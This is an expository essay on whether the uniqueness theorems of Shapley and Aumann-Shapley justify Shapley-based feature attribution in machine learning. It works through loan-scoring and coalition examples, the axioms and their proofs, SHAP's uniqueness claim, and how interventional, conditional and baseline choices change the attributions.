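# Whether the uniqueness theorems behind Shapley-based attribution apply to machine learning models

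## How a prediction is treated as a game, and the argument from uniqueness

Feature attribution methods aim to explain the output of a machine learning model. A model takes a list of features, such as the entries on a loan form, and returns a number. An attribution divides that number, or a change in it, among the features, and people read each feature's share as its contribution to the result. Several of the most popular methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group produces together among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953.

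People who use these methods often defend them by citing a theorem that only one way of dividing a game's payoff among its players satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Shapley proved such a theorem for games with finitely many players, and in 1974 he and Robert Aumann published a counterpart for games with a continuum of infinitesimally small players. Neither theorem is about machine learning, so anyone who cites one to support an explanation has to assume that a model and its features form a game of the right kind.

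### A loan score as a game

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income, debt and age. It gives a score of 540 to an applicant who earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and is 25 years old. The lender wants to explain that score by comparing the applicant with someone who earns $50,000, owes $5,000 and is 45, and who scores 700. The applicant's data are the explicand, the input whose prediction needs explaining. The other person's data are the baseline, the reference input for the comparison. An attribution must divide the 160-point gap among the three features.

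This would be easy if each feature lowered the applicant's score by a fixed number of points, but in most models the effect of one feature depends on the others. The lender can find out how the features interact by running the model on combinations of the two people's feature values, of which there are eight when there are three features.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Score | Points lost |
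|---|---|---|
| none | 700 | 0 |
| income | 640 | 60 |
| debt | 650 | 50 |
| age | 690 | 10 |
| income and debt | 550 | 150 |
| income and age | 630 | 70 |
| debt and age | 640 | 60 |
| all three | 540 | 160 |

This table is a game in the mathematical sense, which is a rule that gives a number to every group of players. The players are the three features, and a feature belongs to a group when it has the applicant's value instead of the baseline's. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. If the company knows its profit for every set of employees, it can ask how much of the total each employee should get.

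The same survey has a section headed "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". A player in a coalitional game can be absent, as when an employee stays at home. But a loan model has no setting for "no income", so someone has to decide what it should output when income is absent. That decision is called the lift because it turns the model into a game. Filling in the baseline's value, as in the table, is one of several possible lifts.

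Someone also has to choose the players. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a real version of the loan problem. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must tell that person the main reasons. To find them, the method compares the applicant with others who passed. Its players are six blocks of related characteristics, so each comparison takes 64 runs of the model, one for every possible group of blocks. The method averages each block's shares over the comparisons, and the block with the largest average becomes the leading candidate for the stated reason. Using single characteristics as players and adding up their shares within each block would not necessarily give the same result.

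### The four basic axioms

Changing income alone to the applicant's level lowers the score by 60 points. If debt is already at the applicant's level, the same change in income lowers it by 100. The extra 40 points appear only when low income and high debt occur together, and the table doesn't determine how to divide them between the two. Game theorists address this by stating conditions, called axioms, that any acceptable division should meet. Four axioms recur throughout the literature, though their names vary.

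Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total, here 160 points. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats this as hardly a separate requirement, since the problem is to divide up the whole gap. Efficiency also rules out very little, since giving each of the three features 53⅓ points satisfies it.

The dummy axiom, also called the null-player property or uninformativeness, rules out that equal split by requiring a share of zero for any feature the model does not use. Under an equal split, age would get a one-third share even in a model where age had no effect on anyone's score.

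Symmetry requires that two players get equal shares if adding either one to any group of the others has the same effect. For a model, Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to two features when the model treats them alike and they have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the baseline. A lender who always switched income first, then debt, then age would break this rule. The shares would be 60, 90 and 10, with debt getting all 40 of the joint points only because it was switched second.

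The remaining axiom is linearity. If one model is the sum of two others, each feature's share in the sum should be the sum of its shares in the parts, and likewise for weighted sums. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution forces a linear form onto the model anyway, so it should keep any linear structure the model already has. In the table, age takes off 10 points whatever the values of the other two features. If the model is the sum of a part that uses only age and a part that uses only income and debt, then linearity, the dummy axiom and efficiency together fix age's share at exactly 10. A rule that divides the 160 points in proportion to what each feature takes off on its own (60, 50 and 10) meets the other three axioms wherever it can be computed, but it gives age 13⅓ points.

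The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can switch, gives 80 to income, 70 to debt and 10 to age. It splits the 40 joint points evenly. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) calls it remarkable that such simple principles are "strong enough to determine a unique allocation rule". The result is surprising because none of the four conditions mentions averages or orderings.

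### Indivisible players and infinitesimal ones

Game theorists have proved uniqueness theorems for games with two quite different kinds of player. In an atomic game, players are indivisible, like the members of a football team, who are each either on the pitch or off it. A finite squad therefore has finitely many possible line-ups.

In a non-atomic, or infinitesimal, game, no single player affects the outcome, and only large collections of players matter. For example, a town that pumps its water from a shared reservoir, at a cost that depends on total use, can divide the bill by treating the litres as players. A single litre makes almost no difference to the cost, and the mathematical idealisation treats the water as infinitely divisible, so that an individual player has no effect at all. A household is a large collection of these players, and its bill is the sum of the costs assigned to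 its water. Unlike a footballer, a household can take part partially, for instance by using half its water.

The loan can be treated as either an atomic or a non-atomic game. In the atomic game, income is a single player with two states, $30,000 and $50,000, and the calculation uses only the eight scores in the table. In the non-atomic game, every dollar of the $20,000 difference (strictly, every fraction of a dollar) is a tiny player. A group may contain half of those dollars, and to calculate its value the lender has to run the model at an income of $40,000, which neither person has. Integrated Gradients, the best-known method of this type, moves all the features together in very small steps from baseline to explicand and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Changes in the model's outputs between those two points can therefore change the shares, even if all eight scores in the table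 stay the same.

Researchers are using the infinitesimal picture at large scale. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) divides measures of collective activity among about 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky, treating each user as "a continuum of participation units" that is added gradually from a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), by Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, treats every point in space as a player in models that predict physical processes, such as the flow of air around a cylinder. The finite picture is less practical here because the players would be the points of a measuring grid, and halving the grid spacing along a line would double their number.

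### The argument from uniqueness

With this vocabulary it is possible to write out the reasoning that leads from the theorems to a choice of method. Authors seldom give it in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good explanation of a prediction satisfies the axioms.
2. Only one method satisfies them.
3. A model with its features is a game of the kind for which mathematicians proved (2).
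4. So that method is the right one.

The uniqueness argument has been part of the field since 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Chen and colleagues write that SHAP was presented as the only solution that satisfies a set of desirable properties, and that this uniqueness depends on first defining a game from the model.

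A clear example from November 2026 is TopoSHAP, a method for neural networks that work on structures such as molecules. Its players include atoms, the bonds between them and the rings they form. Papillon and Miolane (2026), in *TopoSHAP*, list the axioms, call the Shapley value "the unique attribution satisfying four desirable axioms", and give this as their reason for using it. The third premise seems to hold in their case, because their procedure either detaches an atom or a ring from the molecule completely or leaves it alone. They are also cautious in applying the conclusion. When choosing among network designs, they use Shapley values only to order the candidates and then compare fully trained models, because, they say, Shapley values are unreliable for selecting players when two players can do the same job.

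Other 2026 papers state the claim in nearly the same words but differ in scope. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls the Shapley value "the only method satisfying the axioms". That sentence is about games in general, whose players might be features or training examples. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the Shapley value "the only feature attribution method" with the four properties. Shapley's theorem is about dividing the worth of a game among finitely many players. Extending it to all feature attribution methods requires the third premise, which the paper assumes here without mentioning it.

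Stiller and colleagues point out that only certain classes of infinite game have a well-defined Aumann-Shapley value. Unlike most authors, they construct a game from their model and prove that it belongs to such a class, provided the model is smooth enough.

The first premise also has critics. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) complain in *Beyond Shapley Values* that researchers who explain models tend to fall back on the axioms whatever the application. They argue that efficiency is the only axiom that clearly matters for explanation, and that the usual axioms govern only how the numbers in a game combine into shares, not whether the game was a sensible choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are less strict in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They write that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. On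 that view, a user may accept or reject the first premise as long as they state their choice.

The second premise, that only one method satisfies the four axioms, has been proved, but what the proof covers depends on the kind of game. A table in *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* lists both the Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley method as satisfying all four, although the paper notes that the two do not agree in general. This is possible only if the uniqueness claim is restricted to particular games. For the Aumann-Shapley method, the paper adds that uniqueness needs a stronger condition in place of the dummy axiom.

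Much therefore depends on premise (3), which is the one in dispute. If it fails for some model, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that model's explanations. Whether it holds is not obvious even with ordinary credit data, because a single model may take in both categories, which have no intermediate values, and amounts of money, which have any number of them. For example, *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) predicts default among small farm businesses in China from seven continuous features and fourteen categorical ones. Some of its models also use a year of monthly weather indices and loan officers' written notes.

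A challenge came from three researchers at Zest AI, which makes credit-scoring software. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) claimed that most applications of machine learning are not atomic games, in which each player is either fully present or absent, because their variables take continuous values. They wrote that the atomic picture is useful when adding part of a player makes no sense, as with half a player on a sports team, but that most models are not like this.

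## What Shapley's theorem proves about a finite set of players

Whether Ward and colleagues' objection succeeds depends on exactly what Shapley proved about atomic games. His theorem concerns a fixed set N of n players. A game v assigns each group S of these players a number v(S), called the group's worth, and the empty group is worth 0.

Suppose player 1 owns a van, and players 2 and 3 each have a delivery contract that requires the van. Player 2's contract pays 60 and player 3's pays 30. Then v(12) = 60, v(13) = 30 and v(123) = 90, and every other group is worth 0. The problem is how to divide the 90 among the three players.

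### The Shapley formula

Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each of them receives the amount by which the group's worth rises on joining, which is called the player's marginal contribution. These amounts depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φᵢ(v) is player i's share, and P is the group of players who come before i in the order. With three players there are six orders.

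| Order of joining | Player 1 (van) | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | 15 |

Many orders put the same group ahead of player i, and collecting them gives a second version of the formula. If S is the group ahead of i, its members can arrive in |S|! orders, where |S| is their number, and the players behind i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So

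φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all groups S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The groups without player 1, the owner of the van, are the empty group, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Player 1 adds 0, 60, 30 and 90 to their respective values. The sum of these amounts, weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, is again 45.

### The axioms as conditions on games

The theorem is about rules. A rule φ takes any game on N and returns a share for each player. In symbols, the four basic axioms are:

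- Efficiency: in every game v, the shares φᵢ(v) add up to v(N).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every group S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. Such a player is called a null player.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every group S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Such players are interchangeable.
- Linearity: for any games v and w and any numbers a and b, φ(av + bw) = aφ(v) + bφ(w). The game av + bw gives each group S the worth av(S) + bw(S).

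Shapley's own list had only three axioms. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his efficiency axiom applied to any group containing every player who affects a coalition's value, so he needed no separate axiom for null players.

### The proof

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a short proof based on *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975). The proof breaks every game into pieces so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each piece.

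The pieces are unanimity games. For a non-empty group R, the unanimity game u(R) assigns worth 1 to every group that contains all of R and 0 to every other group. Player 2's contract is 60 times the unanimity game of players 1 and 2, since it pays only if both take part.

Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The calculation of the weights starts with the smallest groups. The weight of a single player is that player's worth alone. The weight of a pair is its worth minus the weights of its two members. In general, the weight c(R) is v(R) minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside R. Since v and the earlier weights determine each new weight, only one set of weights works. The 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games therefore form a basis for the space of all games.

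The axioms determine how any rule that satisfies them divides a single piece, c times u(R). Players outside R never change the worth of any group, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. Any two members of R are interchangeable, because a group that lacks both is still worth 0 after either one joins. By symmetry all members of R get the same share, and by efficiency the shares add up to c, so each member gets c divided by the size of R.

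Linearity does the rest. Since v is the sum of its pieces, player i's share in v must be the sum of i's shares in the pieces:

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all groups R that contain i, of c(R)/|R|

So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley value does. In any order, the marginal contributions add up to v(N) and a null player contributes 0, so the same is true of the averages. Two interchangeable players get the same average because swapping their places in every order gives the same set of orders. Each marginal contribution is linear in v, so the average is too.

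The van game has two pieces, 60 times u(12) and 30 times u(13). The first gives 30 each to players 1 and 2, and the second gives 15 each to players 1 and 3, so players 1, 2 and 3 receive totals of 45, 30 and 15. The loan game from the previous section has one piece for each feature alone and one for income and debt together, so the Shapley value splits the 40 joint points evenly between income and debt.

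### Which games the theorem needs

The proof derived the shares in the van game from two other games, one for each contract. The axioms barely constrain the van game on its own. It has no null player and no two interchangeable players, so the dummy and symmetry axioms do not apply, and linearity only relates shares in different games. That leaves efficiency, which any division that adds up to 90 satisfies, including all 90 to the owner of the van, 30 each, or even −10, 50 and 50. The axioms require 45, 30 and 15 only if the same rule must also divide the separate contracts. For the same reason, someone who sees one explanation of one prediction can often check only its total.

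Shapley's axioms single out one rule when they apply to all games on N, but they may not when they apply to only some of them. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that they still single out one rule for monotone games, in which an extra player never lowers a group's worth. They don't for strictly monotone games, in which an extra player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the dummy axiom excludes nothing and an equal split satisfies all four axioms. The loan game is strictly monotone because each feature always takes points off the applicant's score. If a lender considered only such games, the axioms would allow giving each feature 53⅓ points as well as the Shapley value's division of 80, 70 and 10.

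Dubey found a similar gap in games where every group either wins (worth 1) or loses (worth 0), as in a vote. Uniqueness holds for the class of all such games but fails for the class of monotone ones, in which adding members never makes a winning group lose. If any group can win a monotone game, the full group of players also wins. Adding two such games gives the full group a worth of 2, so the sum is not a voting game and the class contains no sums for linearity to apply to. Dubey showed that a variant of one of the axioms restores uniqueness, and the resulting rule is again the Shapley value.

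Despite these failures, uniqueness can be proved using only games derived from the one at hand. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for any game v, it is enough to apply the axioms to the subgames of v and the games built from them by adding and subtracting. A subgame keeps only some of the players active, so the others make no difference.

The van game shows why this works. Making player 3 inactive leaves only player 2's contract, and making player 2 inactive leaves only player 3's. These two subgames are the pieces the proof needed. In larger games the pieces overlap, but it is always possible to isolate them. For example, the piece for a pair is the subgame of that pair minus the subgames of its two members.

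The uniqueness argument therefore doesn't require a lender who wants to explain one score to care how the rule would divide the scores of unrelated models. The subgames of the loan game come from the same eight scores, with one or two features held at the baseline. The lender does have to accept that the axioms, including linearity, should apply to those partial comparisons and to their sums and differences.

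Another way to compute the Shapley value uses only a game and its subgames. Hart's *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) describes this result, which he and Andreu Mas-Colell published the year before. They give each game a single number, called its potential, and pay each player the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. Only one potential makes these payments add up to the group's worth in the game and all its subgames, and the resulting payments are the Shapley value. In the van game, the potential is 0 for single players and for players 2 and 3 together, 30 for players 1 and 2, 15 for players 1 and 3, and 45 for all three. The potential of the full game falls by 45 if player 1 leaves, by 30 if player 2 leaves, and by 15 if player 3 leaves, and these amounts are their Shapley values.

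### What each axiom contributes

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules. Dropping the axioms one at a time gives a sense of how much each one narrows it.

Without the dummy axiom, the equal split satisfies the remaining axioms, and so does any average of it and the Shapley value with fixed weights. Without linearity, one can divide the total equally among all players who are not null. This rule is efficient, gives null players nothing and treats interchangeable players alike. In the van game it gives each player 30, but applying it to the two contracts separately and adding the results gives 45, 30 and 15.

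Dropping symmetry leads to the random-order values, which also average marginal contributions over orders but may give some orders more weight than others. If only the order 1, 2, 3 counts, the owner of the van gets nothing, and players 2 and 3 keep the full value of their contracts.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that symmetry is too restrictive when one feature is known to cause another, because one may then want to credit the cause with the whole effect. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and counted only the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. In their game, a known feature also carries information about the features still unknown, so placing sex early credits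 it with what it reveals about marital status, occupation and working hours.

Frye and colleagues write that their values uniquely satisfy the other three axioms, which is slightly too strong even as a statement about the whole family of weighted averages. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, points out that Weber's theorem replaces symmetry with a monotonicity condition, which requires that nobody get a negative share in a monotone game. Without that condition, some orders can have negative weights. Suppose two partners can earn 90 only together, and the order 1, 2 has a weight of 2 while the order 2, 1 has a weight of −1. Player 1 then gets −90 and player 2 gets 180. This rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but it gives player 1 a negative share even though player 1 never reduces what the partners earn.

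Dropping only efficiency would admit a rule that gives every player 0. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) therefore kept linearity and symmetry and also required that shares not be negative in monotone games and that a player who adds the same amount to every group get that amount. The rules that meet all four conditions, called semivalues, average a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the group the player joins.

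Dubey and colleagues characterized all semivalues that work for any finite number of players. Each is player i's expected marginal contribution when a probability t is drawn at random and every other player joins independently with probability t. Each probability distribution for t gives a different semivalue. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, the only efficient semivalue. Fixing t at one half gives the Banzhaf value, which weights every group of other players equally.

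The Banzhaf value agrees with the Shapley value in the van game because each contract needs only two players. They differ when three partners are all needed to earn 90. The Shapley value gives each partner 30, while the Banzhaf value gives each 22.5 and leaves 22.5 undistributed. But the Banzhaf value has a property that Gevaert and Saeys call 2-efficiency, meaning that merging two players into one does not change their combined share. If two of the three partners merge, they still get 45 under the Banzhaf value, but their combined Shapley share falls from 60 to 45. A lender's choice between blocks and single characteristics as players can therefore change the Shapley shares.

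### Uniqueness without linearity

The Shapley value can also be derived from axioms that don't include linearity, which some critics reject as a requirement for explanations. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1985, Young (1982) keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces Shapley's other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. So a player whose marginal contributions are the same in both games must get the same share in both.

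In the van game, this is enough to determine each player's share. Player 2's marginal contributions are the same as they would be if player 3's contract did not exist. In that smaller game, player 3 contributes nothing, just as in a game where every group is worth 0. Symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0 in the zero game, so player 3 also gets 0 in the smaller game. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable there and split the 60, so player 2 must get 30 in the full game. The same reasoning gives player 3 a share of 15, and efficiency leaves 45 for player 1. Young's general proof uses induction on the number of unanimity games needed to build the game. It does not assume linearity, but the rule that the other conditions determine is linear.

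Young's uniqueness result is also less sensitive than Shapley's to restricting the class of games. Pintér proves that on the class of strictly monotone games, only the Shapley value satisfies Young's conditions, whereas Shapley's own axioms also allow the equal split. He also reports that Neyman's result for a single game still holds when strong monotonicity replaces linearity.

SHAP relies on Young's version of the theorem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states its uniqueness theorem with three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency for a model's prediction, consistency is strong monotonicity, and missingness means that features absent from the input get no credit. The paper mentions that Young also used symmetry, but claims that symmetry is redundant in its setting.

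Sundararajan and Najmi show with a counterexample that symmetry is not redundant. Their model multiplies three features, which all equal 1 in the input being explained and are almost always 0 in the data. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit. Another method switches the features from their data values to 1 in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. The product stays close to 0 until the third feature switches, so that feature gets almost all the credit. This method has all three properties that Lundberg and Lee list, so their theorem is false as they state it.

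A comment titled *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* traces the error to a hidden assumption in their proof that the names of the features do not matter. The names can matter when an explanation draws on outside knowledge, such as which feature causes which. Khmelnitskaya showed that without this assumption, efficiency, the dummy axiom and strong monotonicity together allow every random-order value when there are three or more players.

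Adding symmetry to the theorem's conditions corrects it without changing any SHAP value, because the Shapley value is already symmetric. But the corrected theorem supports using SHAP only for people who want symmetry in their explanations, and Frye and colleagues give a reason why some users might not.

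## How interventional Shapley turns a model into a finite game

Shapley's theorem applies to a game that is already defined, so it does not determine the lift, which is the choice of what a model outputs when some features are absent. Sarpong and Commey describe this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### Three lifts

Let f be the model, x the explicand and S the group of features that are present. The simplest lift uses a single baseline x′. Features in S take their values from x, and all the others take theirs from x′:

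v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′)

Subtracting f(x′) makes the empty group worth 0, as the definition of a game requires. Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley value of this game Baseline Shapley, or BShap. The loan table showed a game of this type, except that it counted points lost.

When no single baseline stands out, one can average over many, such as all the applicants in a lender's records:

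v(S) = E[f(x on S, X′ elsewhere)] − E[f(X′)]

Here E is the average over the baselines X′. The Shapley value of this game is interventional Shapley, also known as Random-Baseline SHAP (*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, 2025).

The conditional lift treats an absent feature as unknown instead of replacing it:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S] − E[f(X)]

The first term of the conditional lift is the model's average output over the people in the data who match the explicand on every feature in S. Suppose only income is present in the loan example. The conditional lift averages the scores of people who actually earn $30,000, and who may have debts typical of that income. The interventional lift sets everyone's income to $30,000, leaves their debts and ages unchanged, and averages the resulting scores. The two lifts are equal if the features are statistically independent,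 but usually differ otherwise.

The model f = x₁·x₂ shows how much depends on this choice. At the explicand (2, 3), its output is 6. The last two rows of the table use a dataset of three equally common points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3).

| Lift | Worth of {1} | Worth of {2} | Worth of {1, 2} | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
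| Average over the data | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Conditional on the data | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Each row is a different game, and each pair of shares is the only one that satisfies Shapley's axioms for its game. The first two rows divide different totals, so it is unsurprising that their shares differ. The shares in the last two rows also differ, even though both rows divide the same total and use the same model, explicand and data. In the conditional game, either feature alone is worth the full amount, because only one data point has x₁ = 2 and only one has x₂ = 3.

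### From an approximation to a method

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional lift. Their uniqueness theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for a lift, so it doesn't establish which lift to use. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they proposed simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional lift becomes the interventional one. If the model is also linear, a single baseline made up of each feature's average is enough. As a result, their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximated interventional values even though their definition was conditional.

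In 2019 several researchers argued that the shortcut was better than the definition. Sundararajan and Najmi based their case on axioms. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game*, started from the idea that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. They showed that the interventional value is the average of the BShap values for the individual baselines, which follows from the linearity of the Shapley value. In the table above, the baselines (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3) give x₁ shares of 3, 2 and 0, which average 1.67.

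The name "interventional" comes from a causal argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat the numbers entered into a model as causes of its output, and distinguish them from the facts about the applicant. Learning that an applicant has little debt may suggest that they have a high income, but entering a lower debt into the model doesn't change the income entered beside it. They argue that if we want to find out what each input does to the output, we should let the other inputs keep their usual distribution, as they would after an intervention. This doesn't require knowing what causes what in the applicant's life. They acknowledge that a 2016 paper on the Quantitative Input Influence method already contained the idea.

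The debate is still unsettled. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional view as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. For tree models, the SHAP software uses the interventional lift by default if the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it estimates the effect of absent features from the number of training examples that followed each branch of the tree. A user can therefore switch to a different game by omitting the optional dataset.

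### Credit for features the model does not use

The main complaint against the conditional lift is that it can credit a feature the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model with two features, a and b, whose output is b². Almost all the data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the outputs are 1 and 4, so the average output is about 2.5. The explicand is a very rare point, (5, 5), with an output of 25. Learning either a = 5 or b = 5 is enough to identify this point, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference of 22.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although a has no effect on the output.

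The same problem appeared with a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional lift also gave credit to the seven unused features, whereas BShap gave them zero.

Continuous features cause another problem for this lift, at least when it relies on exact matches in the training data. If nobody else in the data shares any of the explicand's values, any one feature identifies the person, and all the features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten shares identical. One remedy is to average over patients close to the explicand instead of exact matches, but the shares then depend on how close a patient has to be.

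They also claim that the conditional lift breaks linearity, and Ward and colleagues repeat the claim. Their example is the sum of two models, b² and a. But it treats each model as having one feature and the sum as having two, so the set of players changes along with the model. If both features are players throughout, b's attribution is 11.25 for the first model, 2 for the second and 13.25 for their sum, as linearity requires. Linearity holds in general because conditional averages are linear in the model.

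Conditional shares depend on which unused features count as players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examine this problem using a feature that duplicates another. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise, and both do land heads. Each coin gets 3/8. Now add a third feature that always copies the second coin and that the model ignores. Under the conditional lift, the first coin's share rises to 5/12, and the second coin and its copy get 1/6 each. The interventional lift leaves the two coins at 3/8 and gives the copy nothing.

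### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

A Shapley value can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use without violating the dummy axiom. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the game v, while users usually care about the model f. In the game built from b², feature a is not a null player, because adding it to the empty group raises that group's worth by 22.5. Shapley's axioms all hold for this game, but the attribution violates a separate condition, that a feature should get zero whenever changing it never changes the model's output.

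Each of the four basic axioms therefore has two versions, one about the game v and one about the model f. Shapley's theorem guarantees the versions about v under any lift, but whether the versions about f hold depends on the lift.

| Axiom about f | Single baseline | Average over baselines | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | holds | holds | holds |
| Linearity | holds | holds | holds if the players stay the same |
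| Dummy | holds | holds | can fail if features are dependent |
| Symmetry | holds | can fail if the baselines treat the two features differently | can fail if the data treat the two features differently |

The dummy axiom carries over to the first two lifts because they change only one feature at a time. If the model ignores a feature, switching it from baseline to explicand never changes the output, so the feature is a null player in the game. The conditional lift changes which people it averages over, so its output can change even if the model ignores the feature.

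Merrick and Taly illustrate the dummy and symmetry axioms with two models that recommend whether to hire someone as a furniture mover. One accepts all men and nobody else, and the other accepts only men who lift well. Half of past applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table gives the shares of the two features, sex and lifting, for a man who lifts well.

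| How absent features get values | Men only: sex, lifting | Men who lift well: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the known features | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| From a random past applicant | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Each feature from a different random applicant | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

The first model uses only sex, but the conditional lift gives lifting half the credit, while the other lifts give it none. The second model treats its two features alike, but only the last lift gives them equal credit. When the baselines are random past applicants, sex gets much less credit than lifting because 90% of applicants are men and only half are good lifters.

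Janzing and colleagues don't regard unequal shares of this kind as a fault. They argue that if the question is why an output differs from the average, a value further from its own average should get more of the credit. That seems reasonable, but it means that interventional Shapley doesn't guarantee symmetry for the model unless the baselines are symmetric too.

The dummy axiom for f is also open to dispute. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that it suits some purposes and not others. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the website LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant would want this ranking, since changing a feature that the model ignores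 can't improve a score.

Their other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The type of model they used tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use. A biologist looking for real causes might therefore prefer it.

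A conditional explanation can give credit to a protected characteristic that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could lead a fairness auditor to think the model does use it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same credit can reveal a proxy, as when a lender excludes race but uses a feature that closely tracks it.

### The choice of baseline

After choosing the interventional lift, one must still choose the baselines. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of Shapley algorithms that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely have one, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation. For example, an all-zero baseline may seem neutral for a vision model, where it is a black image, but it is not neutral when it represents an applicant with no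 income, no debt and an age of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this freedom, because the baseline can be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. Applicants can't change their age, so the lender might use a baseline with the applicant's own age. In the loan example, this lowers the baseline score from 700 to 690. The 150-point gap then splits into 80 for income, 70 for debt and nothing for age.

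Merrick and Taly tested a similar idea on a model of LendingClub loans. The model gave a rejected applicant a default score of 0.28. When they compared this applicant with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a share that rounded to 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first explanation might have concluded that those features played no part in the rejection. The second explanation is more useful to this applicant because it shows what set the application apart from the successful ones.

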